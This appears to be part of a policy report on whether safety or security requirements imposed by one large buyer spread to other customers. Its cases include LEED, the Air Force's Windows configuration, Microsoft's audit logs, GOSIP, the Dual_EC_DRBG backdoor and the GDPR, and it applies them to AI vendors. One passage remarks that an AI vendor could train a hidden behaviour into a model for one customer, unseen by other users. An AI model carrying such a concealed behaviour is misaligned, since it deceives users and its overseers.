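Blackburn, Flowers and colleagues (2020), in *Do Pilot and Demonstration Projects Work?*, provide the best later support for the idea that expertise spreads. They studied pilot projects in which volunteers tried out new versions of LEED, such as one for shops. After a pilot was complete, private registrations under the same version roughly doubled in the same ZIP code. Because the study compared different versions of LEED in the same place, general local enthusiasm for green building can't easily explain the result. Organisations that had certified a building near a pilot also completed their later certifications 9% to 12% faster, which suggests they had learned something and were not just following a fashion. However, the doubling started from a very low level and added only about 0.5% to 1.4% to LEED adoption nationwide. The volunteers also included private companies,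 so the study doesn't test government purchasing itself.

Cidell and Cope (2014), in *Factors explaining the adoption and impact of LEED-based green building policies*, studied all US cities with more than 50,000 people. Cities with a green building policy had more registered LEED buildings, but having a policy was not significantly related to the number of certified ones. Many registered buildings were still under construction, so their certificates may have come later. Simcoe and Toffel also counted registrations, and they had only anecdotal evidence that few registered projects fail to get certified.

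Brandtner (2022) argues in *Green American City* that nonprofits were among the first to build green, and that city policies followed these early adopters and gave the practice legitimacy. If so, some of the apparent effect of a policy may be due to local organisations that were already building green. Simcoe and Toffel had checked for this in California and found that earlier LEED activity did not significantly predict which cities would adopt a policy. But their sample of adopters was small, so they could have missed a moderate effect.

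### Skills for evaluating and auditing AI

A government that required audits of AI developers could similarly increase the number of people able to carry them out. Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their result to markets where the government buys little, adopters gain few direct benefits, or standards and technologies are already mature.

They cite a figure of 26% for federal, state and local governments' share of spending on maintenance and repair construction. The US government probably accounts for a much smaller share of AI vendors' revenue. But the supply of auditors depends on the demand for audits, and the government's share of that demand could be large. Brundage and colleagues report that only a few developers take part in outside assessments, all voluntarily.

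AI auditing is not mature. Brundage and colleagues describe a small number of specialised private evaluators, including METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, and a few government bodies. They know of no established precedent for assessing a developer's risk culture or internal processes. Illinois law now requires an audit of AI developers, but Bramwell (2026) writes in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the profession the law describes does not exist. Guaranteed work could help create it, as city building projects seem to have done for LEED professionals. However, learning to evaluate a frontier model is likely to take much longer than preparing for the LEED exam, and evaluators need access that only the developer can give.

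The condition about direct benefits is only partly met. Businesses have reason to pay for checks on risks to themselves. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a certification for business risks from AI systems and agents, which the accountants' body AICPA and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in October 2026. A bank that wants its chatbot tested could benefit from a larger supply of evaluators even if it never sells to the government. More evaluators would also make it cheaper to audit a model for biological weapons risk, but such an audit mainly protects the public, so a developer may still not buy one.

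Laws may also create the auditing profession before government purchasing does. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state and federal bills, executive actions and industry proposals. If enough of the bills pass, developers will need auditors regardless of what government contracts require, and a purchasing rule will deserve less of the credit, as with airbags.

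More auditors help only if they apply a good standard. LEED gives points mainly for design, and the evidence that its buildings cost less to run is mixed. Simcoe and Toffel did not measure the environmental results, and they warn that government purchasing could lock a market into a poor standard, especially one that companies have written to head off stricter regulation. Writing about the White House's AI deal, Desai (2026) asks in *Schellman CEO* who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs a company that sells AI assurance and so has an interest in the answer, but the question matters for purchasing too. If a government contract accepts a weak audit, evaluators will train to provide weak audits, and other customers will find those the easiest to buy.

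## Security requirements in software bought by the US government

A software vendor can ship a required feature to every customer but leave it switched off for all except the one that required it. The feature then protects the other customers only if they find it and turn it on. Something close to this happened after the US Air Force negotiated a locked-down configuration of Windows in 2004. Audit logs spread further after a breach of government mailboxes in 2023, when Microsoft gave many ordinary business customers logs that it had previously sold at a higher price. Around 1990, the government tried to make the OSI networking protocols the common standard, and vendors added them to their products, but buyers mostly used other protocols. In a fourth case, a harmful feature spread, a weak random number generator.

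### The Air Force's Windows settings

In 2003 the National Security Agency (NSA) tested the Air Force's network by trying to break in, and succeeded easily. Badly configured software made more than two-thirds of the intrusions possible, according to *Microsoft Offers Secure Windows … But Only to the Government* (Zetter, 2009). John Gilligan, the Air Force's chief information officer, asked the NSA which settings would stop most attacks. He then asked Microsoft to supply Windows XP with those settings already in place.

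Gilligan had a large contract to offer. SC Media's *Air Force consolidates Microsoft contracts to improve security* describes how the Air Force merged 38 contracts for Microsoft software and nine for support into two agreements. Route Fifty's *Microsoft pact with Air Force could be model for DOD* (2004) puts their value at $509 million and quotes Gilligan as saying that the main reason for the merger was probably security, not savings.

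Accounts differ on how willing Microsoft was. Nextgov's *Lessons From A Software Revolution* (2010) reports that the company's government affairs staff at first objected that the request interfered with decisions that were Microsoft's to make. Gilligan told Zetter that Microsoft agreed quickly and that its chief executive, Steve Ballmer, got personally involved. These accounts could both be true, since the staff in Washington may have objected before Ballmer heard of the request. Smaller customers had less success. Paller, director of research at the SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, told the Senate in *Cyber Security* (2009) that dozens of them had asked for more secure configurations, and that Microsoft had either refused or wanted large consulting fees.

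The configuration fixed more than 600 settings. Administrators' passwords had to differ from ordinary users' passwords. All passwords had to be longer and more complex, and they expired after 60 days. Most staff lost administrator rights, which allow a user, or a virus the user lets in, to change the whole machine. The Air Force made its hardware suppliers load the configuration before delivery.

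The main difficulty was making other software work with it. The Air Force spent two years testing applications and had to rewrite some of its own. Heitkamp (2007) reported to a federal advisory board that more than 75% of the conflicts came from programs that expected ordinary users to have administrator rights or that wrote to restricted parts of Windows. By April 2007 the rollout had reached 92%.

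Gilligan expected the new contracts to save more than $100 million over six years. Paller estimated the savings in operating costs at about that much every year, plus tens of millions of dollars in energy. He also testified that the Air Force now installed security patches in less than 72 hours, down from 57 days. Calls to help desks fell by 40% according to Gilligan, or 50% according to Paller.

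These figures may overstate the effect of the new settings. Merging 47 contracts would probably have saved money even with the old ones, though Gilligan argued that the single configuration made the merger possible. Better management software also helped speed up patching, as the Microsoft security architect Roger Grimes pointed out in a reply that Schneier published in *Secure Version of Windows Created for the U.S. Air Force*.

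Sources use the best-known figure, 85%, in at least three ways. In Nextgov, it is the share of successful attacks that exploited configuration and patching problems. In Paller's testimony, it is the share of attacks that Gilligan wanted the new settings to block. In Zetter's article, it is the share that the settings did block, according to Gilligan. Only the last describes an effect of the settings, and Zetter gives no measurement to support it.

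### The federal desktop standard

In March 2007 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told all federal agencies to adopt common settings for Windows XP and its successor, Vista, by February 2008. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the settings, which were based on the Air Force's and were stricter than Microsoft's defaults. GAO's *Agencies Need to Implement Federal Desktop Core Configuration Requirements* (2010) counts 674 settings in the first full version. The 24 largest agencies had about 3.7 million computers running XP or Vista.

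By September 2009, none of the 24 agencies had applied every setting to every computer. Eleven had finished applying a subset they had chosen themselves, and some agencies had departed from as many as a fifth of the settings. Of the 23 agencies that kept a list of departures, 21 had relaxed the rule on government-approved encryption. Agencies complained that the settings broke custom programs, stopped network printing or blocked legitimate websites. NIST had already removed 40 of the most troublesome settings before the first full version.

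Agencies that could estimate what they had spent on the settings reported tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands of dollars. One expected to save $10 million to $15 million a year on electricity, because the settings also put idle computers to sleep. Two agencies credited the settings with protecting them from recent malicious code, but GAO found that neither OMB nor the agencies had developed ways to measure whether security had improved.

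Even agencies under a direct order from the White House relaxed dozens of settings because the settings caused problems. A company or household with no such order would have been even less willing to put up with them. In the cost condition, c was well above zero for many of these settings, and F was close to zero because a separate version of Windows needed only a settings file. Microsoft therefore had little reason to make the strict configuration standard for everyone.

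### What other Windows buyers got

Paller told the senators that the Air Force's purchase had led Microsoft to build more security into the products it sold to many other buyers. More specifically, he said Microsoft had made a more secure template available to many more organisations at no extra charge. He gave no example of a changed default.

Zetter asked Microsoft whether any of the locked-down configuration had reached consumer versions of Windows and got no answer. Microsoft employees responded after the article appeared, mainly to deny that the Air Force had a special version. Adegbite (2009) wrote in *IRL* that anyone could build a locked-down Windows XP from guides Microsoft had long published. Grimes called the government agencies beta testers for the rest of the world. He wrote that the Air Force used the same product as everyone else and that anyone could download the federal settings,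 including complete, ready-to-install images.

So the strict settings were optional for other customers, who had to know about them to use them. In 2007, when the Air Force had nearly finished its rollout, Microsoft also published a tool that helped companies install Windows on many computers at once. The tool applied the default settings unless the company chose otherwise, and its documentation included a warning that the strictest option significantly reduced usability.

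Oracle had made a similar arrangement with the Energy Department a little earlier. eWeek's *Microsoft, Dell Snag Air Force Deal* mentions a September 2003 contract that required Oracle to deliver its database in a secure configuration. Oracle also offered that configuration to other organisations as an option.

Vendors like to make a feature optional because customers who dislike it can leave it off, so the vendor loses no sales. A buyer who wants to help the public may require a safety property in the vendor's general product. But unless the contract also requires the property to be on by default, the vendor can comply by adding a setting that few customers will ever see. An AI vendor could do the same with a filter that each business customer has to turn on for itself.

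Windows did become stricter for everyone in one respect. Vista introduced User Account Control, which limits what programs can do without an administrator's approval, and turned it on by default. Heitkamp lists this feature among the benefits of moving the government to Vista. But the Air Force's contract was probably not the main cause, because Bill Gates had told all of Microsoft in 2002 to choose security over new features, before the NSA tested the Air Force's network.

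The purchase may have helped other buyers more by changing the software that runs on Windows. OMB wanted suppliers to certify that their products worked under the federal settings. A developer who rewrites a program so that it no longer needs administrator rights will normally sell the new version to everyone, because there is no reason to maintain the old one. Any company could then take administrator rights away from its staff with less disruption. Nobody seems to have measured this effect, and it may have been small, because only eight of the 24 agencies had put the requirement into their contracts when GAO reviewed them.

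### Microsoft's audit logs

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the ambassador to China. The group had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let it forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in. An official inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), found that Microsoft could have prevented the breach and still did not know how the group had got the key.

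The State Department noticed the intrusion first because its G5 licence included a log, called MailItemsAccessed, that agencies with the cheaper licence did not have. The log records when someone opens a message or copies a folder, from which address and with which program. The department's security team had written an alert that searched this log for unusual access. The alert had given false alarms before, but the team investigated anyway and called Microsoft on June 16.

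On July 19 Microsoft announced in *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* that customers of its standard audit service would get the email log and more than 30 other types of log at no extra charge. They would also be able to look back through 180 days of logs instead of 90.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Microsoft began adding the new logs |
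| October 2023 | It began extending storage to 180 days, for enterprise customers worldwide and then for governments |
| February 2024 | After a six-month pilot, the new logs began reaching all federal civilian agencies that used the audit service, whatever their licence |
| May 2024 | All commercial customers worldwide had access |
| June 2024 | Microsoft completed the rollout |

The Defense Department and civilian agencies got Microsoft's expanded cloud logs first, for reasons of national security, according to CISA's *Microsoft Expanded Cloud Logs Implementation Playbook* (2025). CISA is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend the government's civilian networks. The playbook, which explains how to find intruders with the logs, also went to federal agencies first, in February 2024, and to everyone else in January 2025.

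For customers with enterprise licences, Microsoft switched on nearly all the new logs automatically. That makes this a much stronger case of spread than the Windows settings, where each customer had to act. But there were several gaps:

- Two logs of what people search for in their email and shared files stayed off by default, although Microsoft itself described them as critical for tracing an attacker.
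- Small-business licences such as Microsoft 365 Business Basic included auditing, but customers had to turn it on. CISA wrote in January 2025 that this would change, though Microsoft guidance on auditing the use of AI tools also describes auditing as off by default for small and medium-sized businesses.
- The announcement covered government and commercial customers, not people with personal email accounts, and the hackers had read some of those too.

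The logs were also not quite free. ckahsen (2024), in *CISA, OMB, ONCD and Microsoft collaborate on new logging playbook*, a post by one of Microsoft's security specialists, warned that they could send up to ten times as much data into a customer's own monitoring system, and many such systems charge by volume. Logs do not stop intruders themselves, so they help only an organisation that has someone to read them. The State Department's alert worked because its staff had written it and then took it seriously.

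However, one customer's log can protect others. After the State Department called, Microsoft used the same kind of record to find the other 21 organisations, then blocked the forged tokens for everyone. Those organisations benefited whether or not they had paid for the log. A filter on one customer's account does much less for anyone else, unless the vendor learns from what the filter catches.

### Who caused the change in the logs

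CISA gave much of the credit to its own work and its cooperation with Microsoft. Its teams had spent several years identifying logs that defenders needed but that cost extra under Microsoft's basic enterprise licence. Jen Easterly, its director, said CISA and Microsoft had worked on the problem for over a year, so the talks had started well before the breach. Microsoft confirmed that CISA had helped choose the logs.

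CISA relied on persuasion in these talks, with some leverage because federal agencies are such large customers. It was not buying anything itself, and no purchase contract appears to have required the change. OMB had also ordered agencies to keep better logs, so those on the cheaper licence had to either pay Microsoft more or fail to comply. The government therefore had a budget reason as well as a security reason to want the logs included.

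The timing suggests that the breach was the immediate cause. Microsoft announced the change eight days after it disclosed the intrusion, while more than a year of talks before that had produced no announcement. CIO Dive attributes the reversal to lawmakers' public rebukes of the company for charging extra. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended free logging by default as a minimum for all cloud providers, but its report came out eight months after Microsoft's decision.

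F was zero because Microsoft was already selling the logs as a premium product, so a separate version existed. Microsoft would then share the logs with everyone only if c fell to zero or below, which publicity could have caused. Once everyone knew that customers with the cheaper licence would have missed the intrusion, continuing to charge for the logs might have lost Microsoft more in goodwill and customers than it earned. Microsoft also limited what it gave up by reserving faster access to the data and a year of storage, extendable to ten, for premium customers.

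The government probably shaped the result. Without CISA's earlier work, Microsoft might have released fewer logs or taken longer to decide which ones mattered. But a scandal also helped, and a buyer that wants to repeat this success can't count on a well-timed one.

### GOSIP and the unused protocols

Decades earlier the government had tried to change how all computers communicate. In the 1980s computers from different manufacturers often could not exchange data, and international standards bodies were developing a common set of protocols called Open Systems Interconnection, or OSI. In 1988 the US government adopted the Government Open Systems Interconnection Profile (GOSIP), a purchasing standard based on OSI. From August 1990 federal agencies had to ask for OSI support when buying new networking products.

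Agencies did not have to stop buying anything else. Cerf and Mills (1990), in *Explaining the Role of GOSIP*, assured the engineers who ran the early internet that agencies could keep using the internet's protocols, TCP/IP, alongside OSI. Sun Microsystems complied by selling OSI software as an extra package, and Digital Equipment by building OSI into a new version of its own networking system. An agency could buy a computer that met the standard, leave the OSI software unused and keep using TCP/IP. Agencies could also apply for waivers.

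Other buyers had even less reason to switch. TCP/IP already worked, came with widely used versions of Unix and connected its users to a growing network, while OSI software was often expensive and late. Even a free copy could be useless, because a protocol is worth little to someone whose correspondents don't use it. The airbag in a Ford Tempo protected its driver however few other cars had one, but an OSI email program needed other people with OSI email. Government orders put more copies of OSI software into offices but did little to increase the number of people using it.

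TCP/IP had spread with government help. The Defense Department paid for its development and required every computer on the ARPANET, the internet's main predecessor, to switch to it on January 1, 1983. *Inventing the Internet* (Abbate, 1999) describes a $20 million fund that helped computer manufacturers add TCP/IP to their products. Unlike GOSIP, which applied only to what people bought, the ARPANET rule applied to what they used, since a machine that failed to switch could no longer communicate normally with the rest of the network.

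In 1994 a federal panel recommended letting agencies choose other protocols, and in May 1995 NIST revised GOSIP so that agencies no longer had to buy OSI products. By then the internet was opening to the public on TCP/IP. A count of the products that supported OSI in 1992 would have made GOSIP look successful.

### Dual_EC_DRBG, a harmful feature that spread

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict the numbers behind a key can work out the key. In June 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA, and its structure would let whoever chose its constants predict its output.

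The generator keeps a secret number s and uses two public constants, P and Q, which are points on a mathematical curve. It is easy to multiply a point by a number but practically impossible to work backwards from the result to the number. In each round the generator does two things:

- it outputs most of the digits of the point sQ;
- it replaces s with a new secret, taken from the point sP.

Suppose whoever chose the constants made P = dQ and kept d. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, so this person can try all 65,536 possible values to recover sQ. Only someone with d can then calculate d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP, which reveals the next secret and every number after it.

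Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out the danger at a conference in 2007. They did not accuse anyone of knowing d, and no public evidence has settled whether the NSA knows it. But in September 2013 newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using the generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, and formally removed it from the standard in 2015.

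Government purchasing helped the generator spread, though less directly than in the other cases. Federal agencies can generally buy only encryption products that have passed government validation, which requires an approved random number generator. Vendors could meet that rule with any approved generator, so it did not force them to choose this one. Vendors differed widely in how they used it.

| Product | Status of Dual_EC_DRBG | Who relied on it |
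|---|---|---|
| RSA's BSAFE encryption library | Default from 2004 | Customers who did not change the setting |
| Windows, from an update to Vista | Available but not the default | Programs that specifically asked for it |
| The version of OpenSSL validated for government use | Available, but a bug stopped it working | Nobody |
| Juniper's ScreenOS firewalls | In use, with Juniper's own value for Q | Customers with affected versions |

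OpenSSL, a free encryption library, is a clear example of a feature that was present but unused. Its developers had added a random number generator because a paying sponsor asked for it. In December 2013 they disclosed that the generator had never worked in the version validated for government use, and that no user had complained. The sponsor's requirement had put the generator in every copy of that version without affecting anyone's security.

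RSA's library did much more damage because other companies built products on it and many would have kept its default. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default. RSA denied that it had ever knowingly weakened its products. If the report is right, one customer paid to set the default for all the others, whereas the Air Force apparently never asked Microsoft to change the default settings for the public.

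The harmful default may also have been easier to sell than a protective one. Users notice when a security setting stops their printer from working, and some will complain or switch to a competitor, which raises c. But the output of a weak random number generator looks as random as that of a good one. RSA's customers had no reason to complain until someone explained the mathematics, so RSA had few lost sales to weigh against the payment. An AI vendor that trained a hidden behaviour into a model for one customer would have the same advantage, since other users might never see it.

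In 2012 an intruder altered the code of Juniper's firewalls, replacing the company's value for Q with one that would let whoever had chosen it decrypt customers' private connections. Juniper discovered the change only in December 2015. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Juniper Dual EC Incident*, Checkoway and colleagues (2016) showed that the attacker had needed to change very little, because the firewalls already contained a generator that worked as a back door for anyone who could choose its constants.

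## The EU's data protection law and users outside Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect on May 25, 2018, limits what companies in the EU, and foreign companies that serve people there, may do with personal data. A company needs a legal justification, such as the person's consent, to collect the data. People can ask to see what a company holds about them, correct it, have it deleted or take a copy to a competitor. Fines can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue. The law usually does not cover an American website's dealings with visitors in America.

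Many lawyers expected users outside Europe to benefit from the GDPR too, because companies would find one set of privacy practices cheaper than two. *Cost-Based California Effects* (Frankenreiter, 2022) traces the idea back to at least 2000, when the law professor Gregory Shaffer predicted that companies would struggle to treat Europeans and Americans differently. By 2019, people widely regarded the GDPR as a privacy law for the whole world, according to *Global Data Privacy* (Schwartz, 2019), though Schwartz thought the usual explanation too simple. Most American services kept the strongest rights for Europeans, but some of the largest companies were at least partly exceptions.

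### What Microsoft, Google and Facebook promised

Microsoft (2018) made the clearest promise. Four days before the GDPR took effect, it announced that all its consumer customers worldwide would get the law's core rights, including the right to delete their data or move it elsewhere. More than 1,600 of its engineers had worked on GDPR projects, and customers could exercise their rights through an online dashboard. Once Microsoft had built these tools for Europeans, offering them to everyone else probably cost little.

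Google promised less. In *Our preparations for Europe's new data protection law*, Malcolm (2018), one of Google's legal directors, committed the company to complying with the GDPR across the services it provides in the EU. Google rewrote its privacy policy for all users and improved their account controls, but Malcolm told users that the new policy changed nothing about how Google processed their information.

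Facebook offered the same privacy settings everywhere but stopped short of promising European-style rights, according to the Associated Press article *Microsoft pledges to extend EU data rights worldwide* (2018). In *Complying With New Privacy Laws and Offering New Privacy Protections to Everyone*, two Facebook executives, Egan and Beringer (2018), wrote that there was "nothing different about the controls and protections we offer around the world". They also wrote that people in the EU and Canada would get to choose whether to turn on face recognition, which Facebook had offered in most other places for years. A later US government complaint alleged that Facebook had turned the feature on automatically for many Americans. The allegation was part of a case that Facebook settled for $5 billion in 2019.

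Facebook meanwhile reduced the number of users the GDPR would protect. Every user outside the United States and Canada had a contract with its Irish subsidiary, so the law would have covered almost 1.9 billion people. The Irish Times' *Facebook to put 1.5bn users out of reach of new EU GDPR* reports that the company moved 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to a contract under US law. These users could no longer complain to Ireland's data protection regulator or go to Irish courts. Facebook said that it applied the same protections everywhere and had made the change because EU law requires specific wording in privacy notices. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, moved its non-European users to a US contract in the same month as Microsoft's promise, and also said that all its users had the same privacy protections.

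The company could easily use different contracts in different regions even when it chose to keep the product the same. A user in Brazil could therefore have the same privacy settings as a user in Germany but fewer ways to enforce them.

### How other services changed their policies

Frankenreiter tested whether most American services had done what Google and Facebook did. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites once a week from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of these sites, 357 were popular in the United States and belonged to companies based outside the EU. Frankenreiter downloaded their policies from the United States, or through a service that made the computer appear to be there, to get the version that Americans saw. The other 336 sites, included for comparison, served users in Germany and the UK, which was still in the EU.

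A computer program first measured how much the policies had changed by comparing three-word sequences in successive versions to find new text, counting words, and searching for vocabulary that had become common when the GDPR took effect. In the two weeks around that date, the American sites added almost 20% new text on average, far more than at any other time. From April to July 2018, their policies grew by about 17%, compared with 60% for the European sites. In those months, 37% of the American sites added no new text, and only 18% changed their policies as much as Google and Facebook, whose policies were more than three-quarters new.

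The two groups contained different kinds of sites, which might explain some of the gap. Frankenreiter therefore also looked at 67 services that had one policy for Americans and another for Europeans. Amazon, for example, rewrote its European policies three days before the GDPR took effect but left its American one unchanged. On average, the share of new text was 13.7 percentage points higher in the services' European policies than in their American ones.

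New text in a privacy policy doesn't necessarily give all users new rights. Pinterest changed its policy for everyone, but introduced the list of rights with the words "If you're an EEA user", which limits them to users in the EU and a few neighbouring countries. A program that only counts words would treat this as an improvement for Americans. To avoid this error, people read the policies of 246 of the sites and scored them on nine GDPR requirements, seven about users' rights and two about the legal basis for collecting data.

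| Policies in October 2018 | Average score out of 9 | Sites that met most of the requirements |
|---|---|---|
| European sites | 6.13 | 73 of 96 |
| American sites, for EU users | 2.98 | 52 of 150 |
| American sites, for US users | 1.23 | 10 of 150 |

The European sites had averaged only 1.57 in April, so the GDPR very likely caused the increase. Many of the American sites made little attempt to comply for anyone, which lowers both of their averages. But 58 of the 150 gave Europeans better terms than Americans, and most of the sites that improved their terms for Europeans did not improve them for everyone. Americans did gain something, since 44 sites strengthened their protections for US users and only 10 weakened them.

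Some of these gains did not last. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019, the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

### Dating sites and very large sites

Under the cost condition, small sites and sites with a large share of European visitors should be the most likely to apply one policy to everyone, because they have fewer users outside Europe.

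Frankenreiter checked this on 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. A site's share of European visitors made no significant difference to whether it treated everyone alike, but larger sites were more likely to do so. In the statistical model, the chance of offering everyone the same stronger protections was 24% for an online shop with 22 million monthly visitors, 40% for a shop with 113 million, and 81% for a dating or adult site with 22 million. These percentages are rough because the sample is small.

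Dating site users probably prefer a service that promises to protect their data, because they have more to lose than an online shop's customers if someone misuses it. For such a site c may be negative. Difficulty in locating visitors is a less likely explanation, because a dating site can tell where its visitors are as easily as an online shop can.

Frankenreiter suggests several ways a foreign law could lead these sites to offer everyone stronger rights that they had not offered before, even if customers already wanted them. Enforcement of the law can make a company's promise more believable, and publicity about the law can make users care more about their rights. The company may also have already paid the fixed costs of complying in Europe, which makes it cheaper to offer the same rights elsewhere. In all these cases the protection spreads because of the law, but it will not reach the customers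 of a company that expects to lose money by offering it.

The behaviour of the largest sites is harder to explain. People may worry more about what a powerful company does with their data, or the companies may have hoped to convince American politicians that the United States did not need a privacy law. Facebook made its promise during the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained millions of users' data. Bad publicity may have reduced c for Facebook, as it probably did for Microsoft's audit logs after the 2023 breach.

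### Tracking in ten countries

In *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) measured what websites did rather than what their privacy policies promised. In January 2025, they used servers in ten countries to visit 525 of the world's most popular .com sites. They counted each site's connections over 60 seconds to outside companies that track visitors for advertising, analytics or social media. The software did not click on any cookie banners, the notices that tell visitors about tracking or ask them to accept it.

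The main comparison uses the 420 sites that loaded in all ten countries. These sites made an average of 4.8 tracker connections each when visited from Germany and Spain, 50.5% fewer than the average of 9.7 from the other eight countries. The highest averages were 11.7 in California and 11.2 in Australia, where the law lets sites track people until they opt out.

Sites also differed in where they showed a cookie banner.

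| Countries where the site showed a banner | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 119 | 28% |
| None | 97 | 23% |
| Germany and Spain, with at most one other country | 107 | 25% |
| Any other combination | 97 | 23% |

Yu and colleagues see the 119 sites that show banners everywhere as evidence of a moderate Brussels Effect. But they conclude that EU law works mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU and leaves most others exposed to the usual tracking. Even the moderate effect is uncertain, because all ten countries generally require sites to tell visitors about tracking, and some of the 119 sites may have been responding to those laws.

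The same kind of banner may also protect an American much less than a German, because the site can start tracking before the visitor has answered. Yu and colleagues tested 36 of the sites by hand, comparing what happened when a visitor ignored the banner with what happened when they accepted. Ignoring it reduced tracker connections by 48.5% in Germany but by only 21.1% in California.

Companies can buy tools that treat visitors differently depending on their location. In almost a quarter of the visits, the site contacted a location service run by OneTrust, which sells software for managing consent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a tool costs $10,000 a year and a site has 20 million visitors outside Europe. The site would save money by using the tool if giving those visitors European protection cost more than a twentieth of a cent per visitor per year. Lost advertising income could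 easily exceed that.

*RegTrack* (2026) similarly found banners on 60% to 61% of sites visited from the EU, and much less tracking there than elsewhere before the visitor clicked on anything. On sites without a visible banner, it counted 8 to 10 tracking domains from EU locations and 37 to 58 from elsewhere, so some sites seem to reduce tracking for Europeans without telling them. Much of the Europeans' advantage disappeared once they clicked "Accept".

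Brazil based its data protection law closely on the GDPR, but popular sites showed banners there far less often than in Germany or Spain. Yu and colleagues suspect that weak enforcement is the reason, since Brazil's regulator has mostly punished data breaches and other basic failures. EU authorities, by contrast, had imposed 833 fines, worth about €3 billion in total, on companies that processed data without a sufficient legal basis.

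The study loaded each page once from a server, which does not behave like a real person, and a connection to a tracker does not prove that the tracker kept any data. Google, whose trackers are among the most common, paid for the research. Yu and colleagues caution that they can show only a correlation between a country's law and the tracking there.

The study's lack of data from before 2018 is a more serious problem for judging spread. If the GDPR had led a site to remove five trackers for everyone and another five for Europeans only, the study would have detected only the second five. Its figures show how much less protection people outside the EU had in 2025, but not how much they had gained since 2018.

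### Evidence that other users benefited

Before-and-after studies suggest that users outside Europe gained something from the GDPR. Christian Peukert and coauthors found that websites used fewer outside services after it took effect, including in situations the law did not cover. Frankenreiter calls this perhaps the strongest evidence that rules spread because of the cost of treating Europeans separately, and accepts that a study of privacy policies could miss this effect. A company can limit a right to Europeans with one sentence in its privacy policy, but limiting a change in its website's design may be harder.

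However, the 2025 measurements suggest that this kind of change had also become easy to limit to certain countries, because many sites connected to different numbers of trackers in different countries. Both findings could be right, since a site's owner may have reviewed its trackers in 2018, removed the least useful ones for everyone, and later installed software that blocks the rest only for Europeans.

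Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) present the main challenge to Frankenreiter's conclusion in *Filling the Void*. They read the privacy policies of 177 firms and found that 75% used the same policy for their American and European websites. They consider this consistent with the idea that separate standards are costly. The figure alone does not show that these firms gave Americans and Europeans the same rights, because Pinterest also showed everyone the same policy but reserved certain rights for Europeans.

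In an interview for NYU Law's *Catching Spills*, Marotta-Wurgler said that firms were more likely to extend European protections to Americans when the terms were cheap to comply with. The best predictor was whether a firm had a physical presence in the EU. She suggested that European staff, including lawyers, may persuade their American colleagues to take the GDPR seriously. The law itself may be part of the reason, since it covers data that a company's European office handles, wherever the user lives. It would therefore have covered Facebook's users in Africa and Asia if the company had not changed their contracts.

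If Marotta-Wurgler is right about the lawyers, F includes the difficulty of getting the same employees to work to two standards. A cheap tool for sorting visitors would not remove that difficulty, so internal procedures could spread further than rights do. Google, for example, said it had improved the privacy review that every product must pass before launch. A company could run a weaker review for products it sells only outside Europe, but most of Google's products are available both in Europe and elsewhere.

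### AI layers that resemble privacy settings

Frankenreiter warned in ProMarket that digital products may be easier to customise than physical ones such as cars, so the results for websites may not apply to other products. AI models are digital, but some of their layers are much harder to customise than a website.

| Change at a website | Who seems to have benefited | Most similar AI layer |
|---|---|---|
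| A right to have data deleted | Mostly Europeans | Contract |
| No tracking without consent | Mostly Europeans | Filter or system prompt |
| Outside services removed from the site's design | Some users everywhere | Post-training |
| Stricter internal privacy reviews | Probably users everywhere | Company practice |

Filters, system prompts and contract terms are most like privacy settings, because a vendor can vary them by account or country. None of these GDPR changes required a company to build its main product a second time, so none is a good equivalent for changing a model's training data. The GDPR is therefore weak evidence of whether a vendor would train a separate model for one customer.

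The comparison with data protection law is least certain for post-training. Removing a tracker from a website looked like a change for everyone until consent software made it easy to vary trackers by country. Better tools could similarly let a vendor switch a model's trained refusal on or off for each customer. A requirement that spreads today because separate versions are expensive might then stop spreading, even if it stayed the same.

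Frontier AI companies may also behave less like the typical website than like Google and Facebook in 2018, because there are only a few of them and they attract a lot of public attention. Four of the five largest online services in Frankenreiter's study adopted one GDPR-style policy for everyone, although they could have afforded to keep two. A prominent AI vendor might likewise extend a customer's safety requirement to all users for the sake of its reputation. But it could withdraw the protection later, as Airbnb did with its deletion right, unless the other users' contracts also guaranteed it.

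## Government clouds, business plans and fine-tuned versions

AI vendors meet most of what large customers ask for by changing the servers, the contract or the account settings rather than the model. US agencies use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini under security rules that change little for the public. Businesses get a promise that the vendor will not train on their conversations, while people on free plans usually have to turn training off in their settings. Google is the best exception, because it certified its ordinary cloud for government work instead of building a separate one.

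### What FedRAMP requires

A US agency generally can't put federal information on a vendor's cloud service until the service has passed a security review under FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. The White House budget office, OMB, created the programme in 2011 so that agencies could reuse each other's reviews, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. In *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, Young (2024), then OMB's director, told agencies to presume that a service is secure enough for work at the security level it was authorised for, unless they have a demonstrable need for more security.

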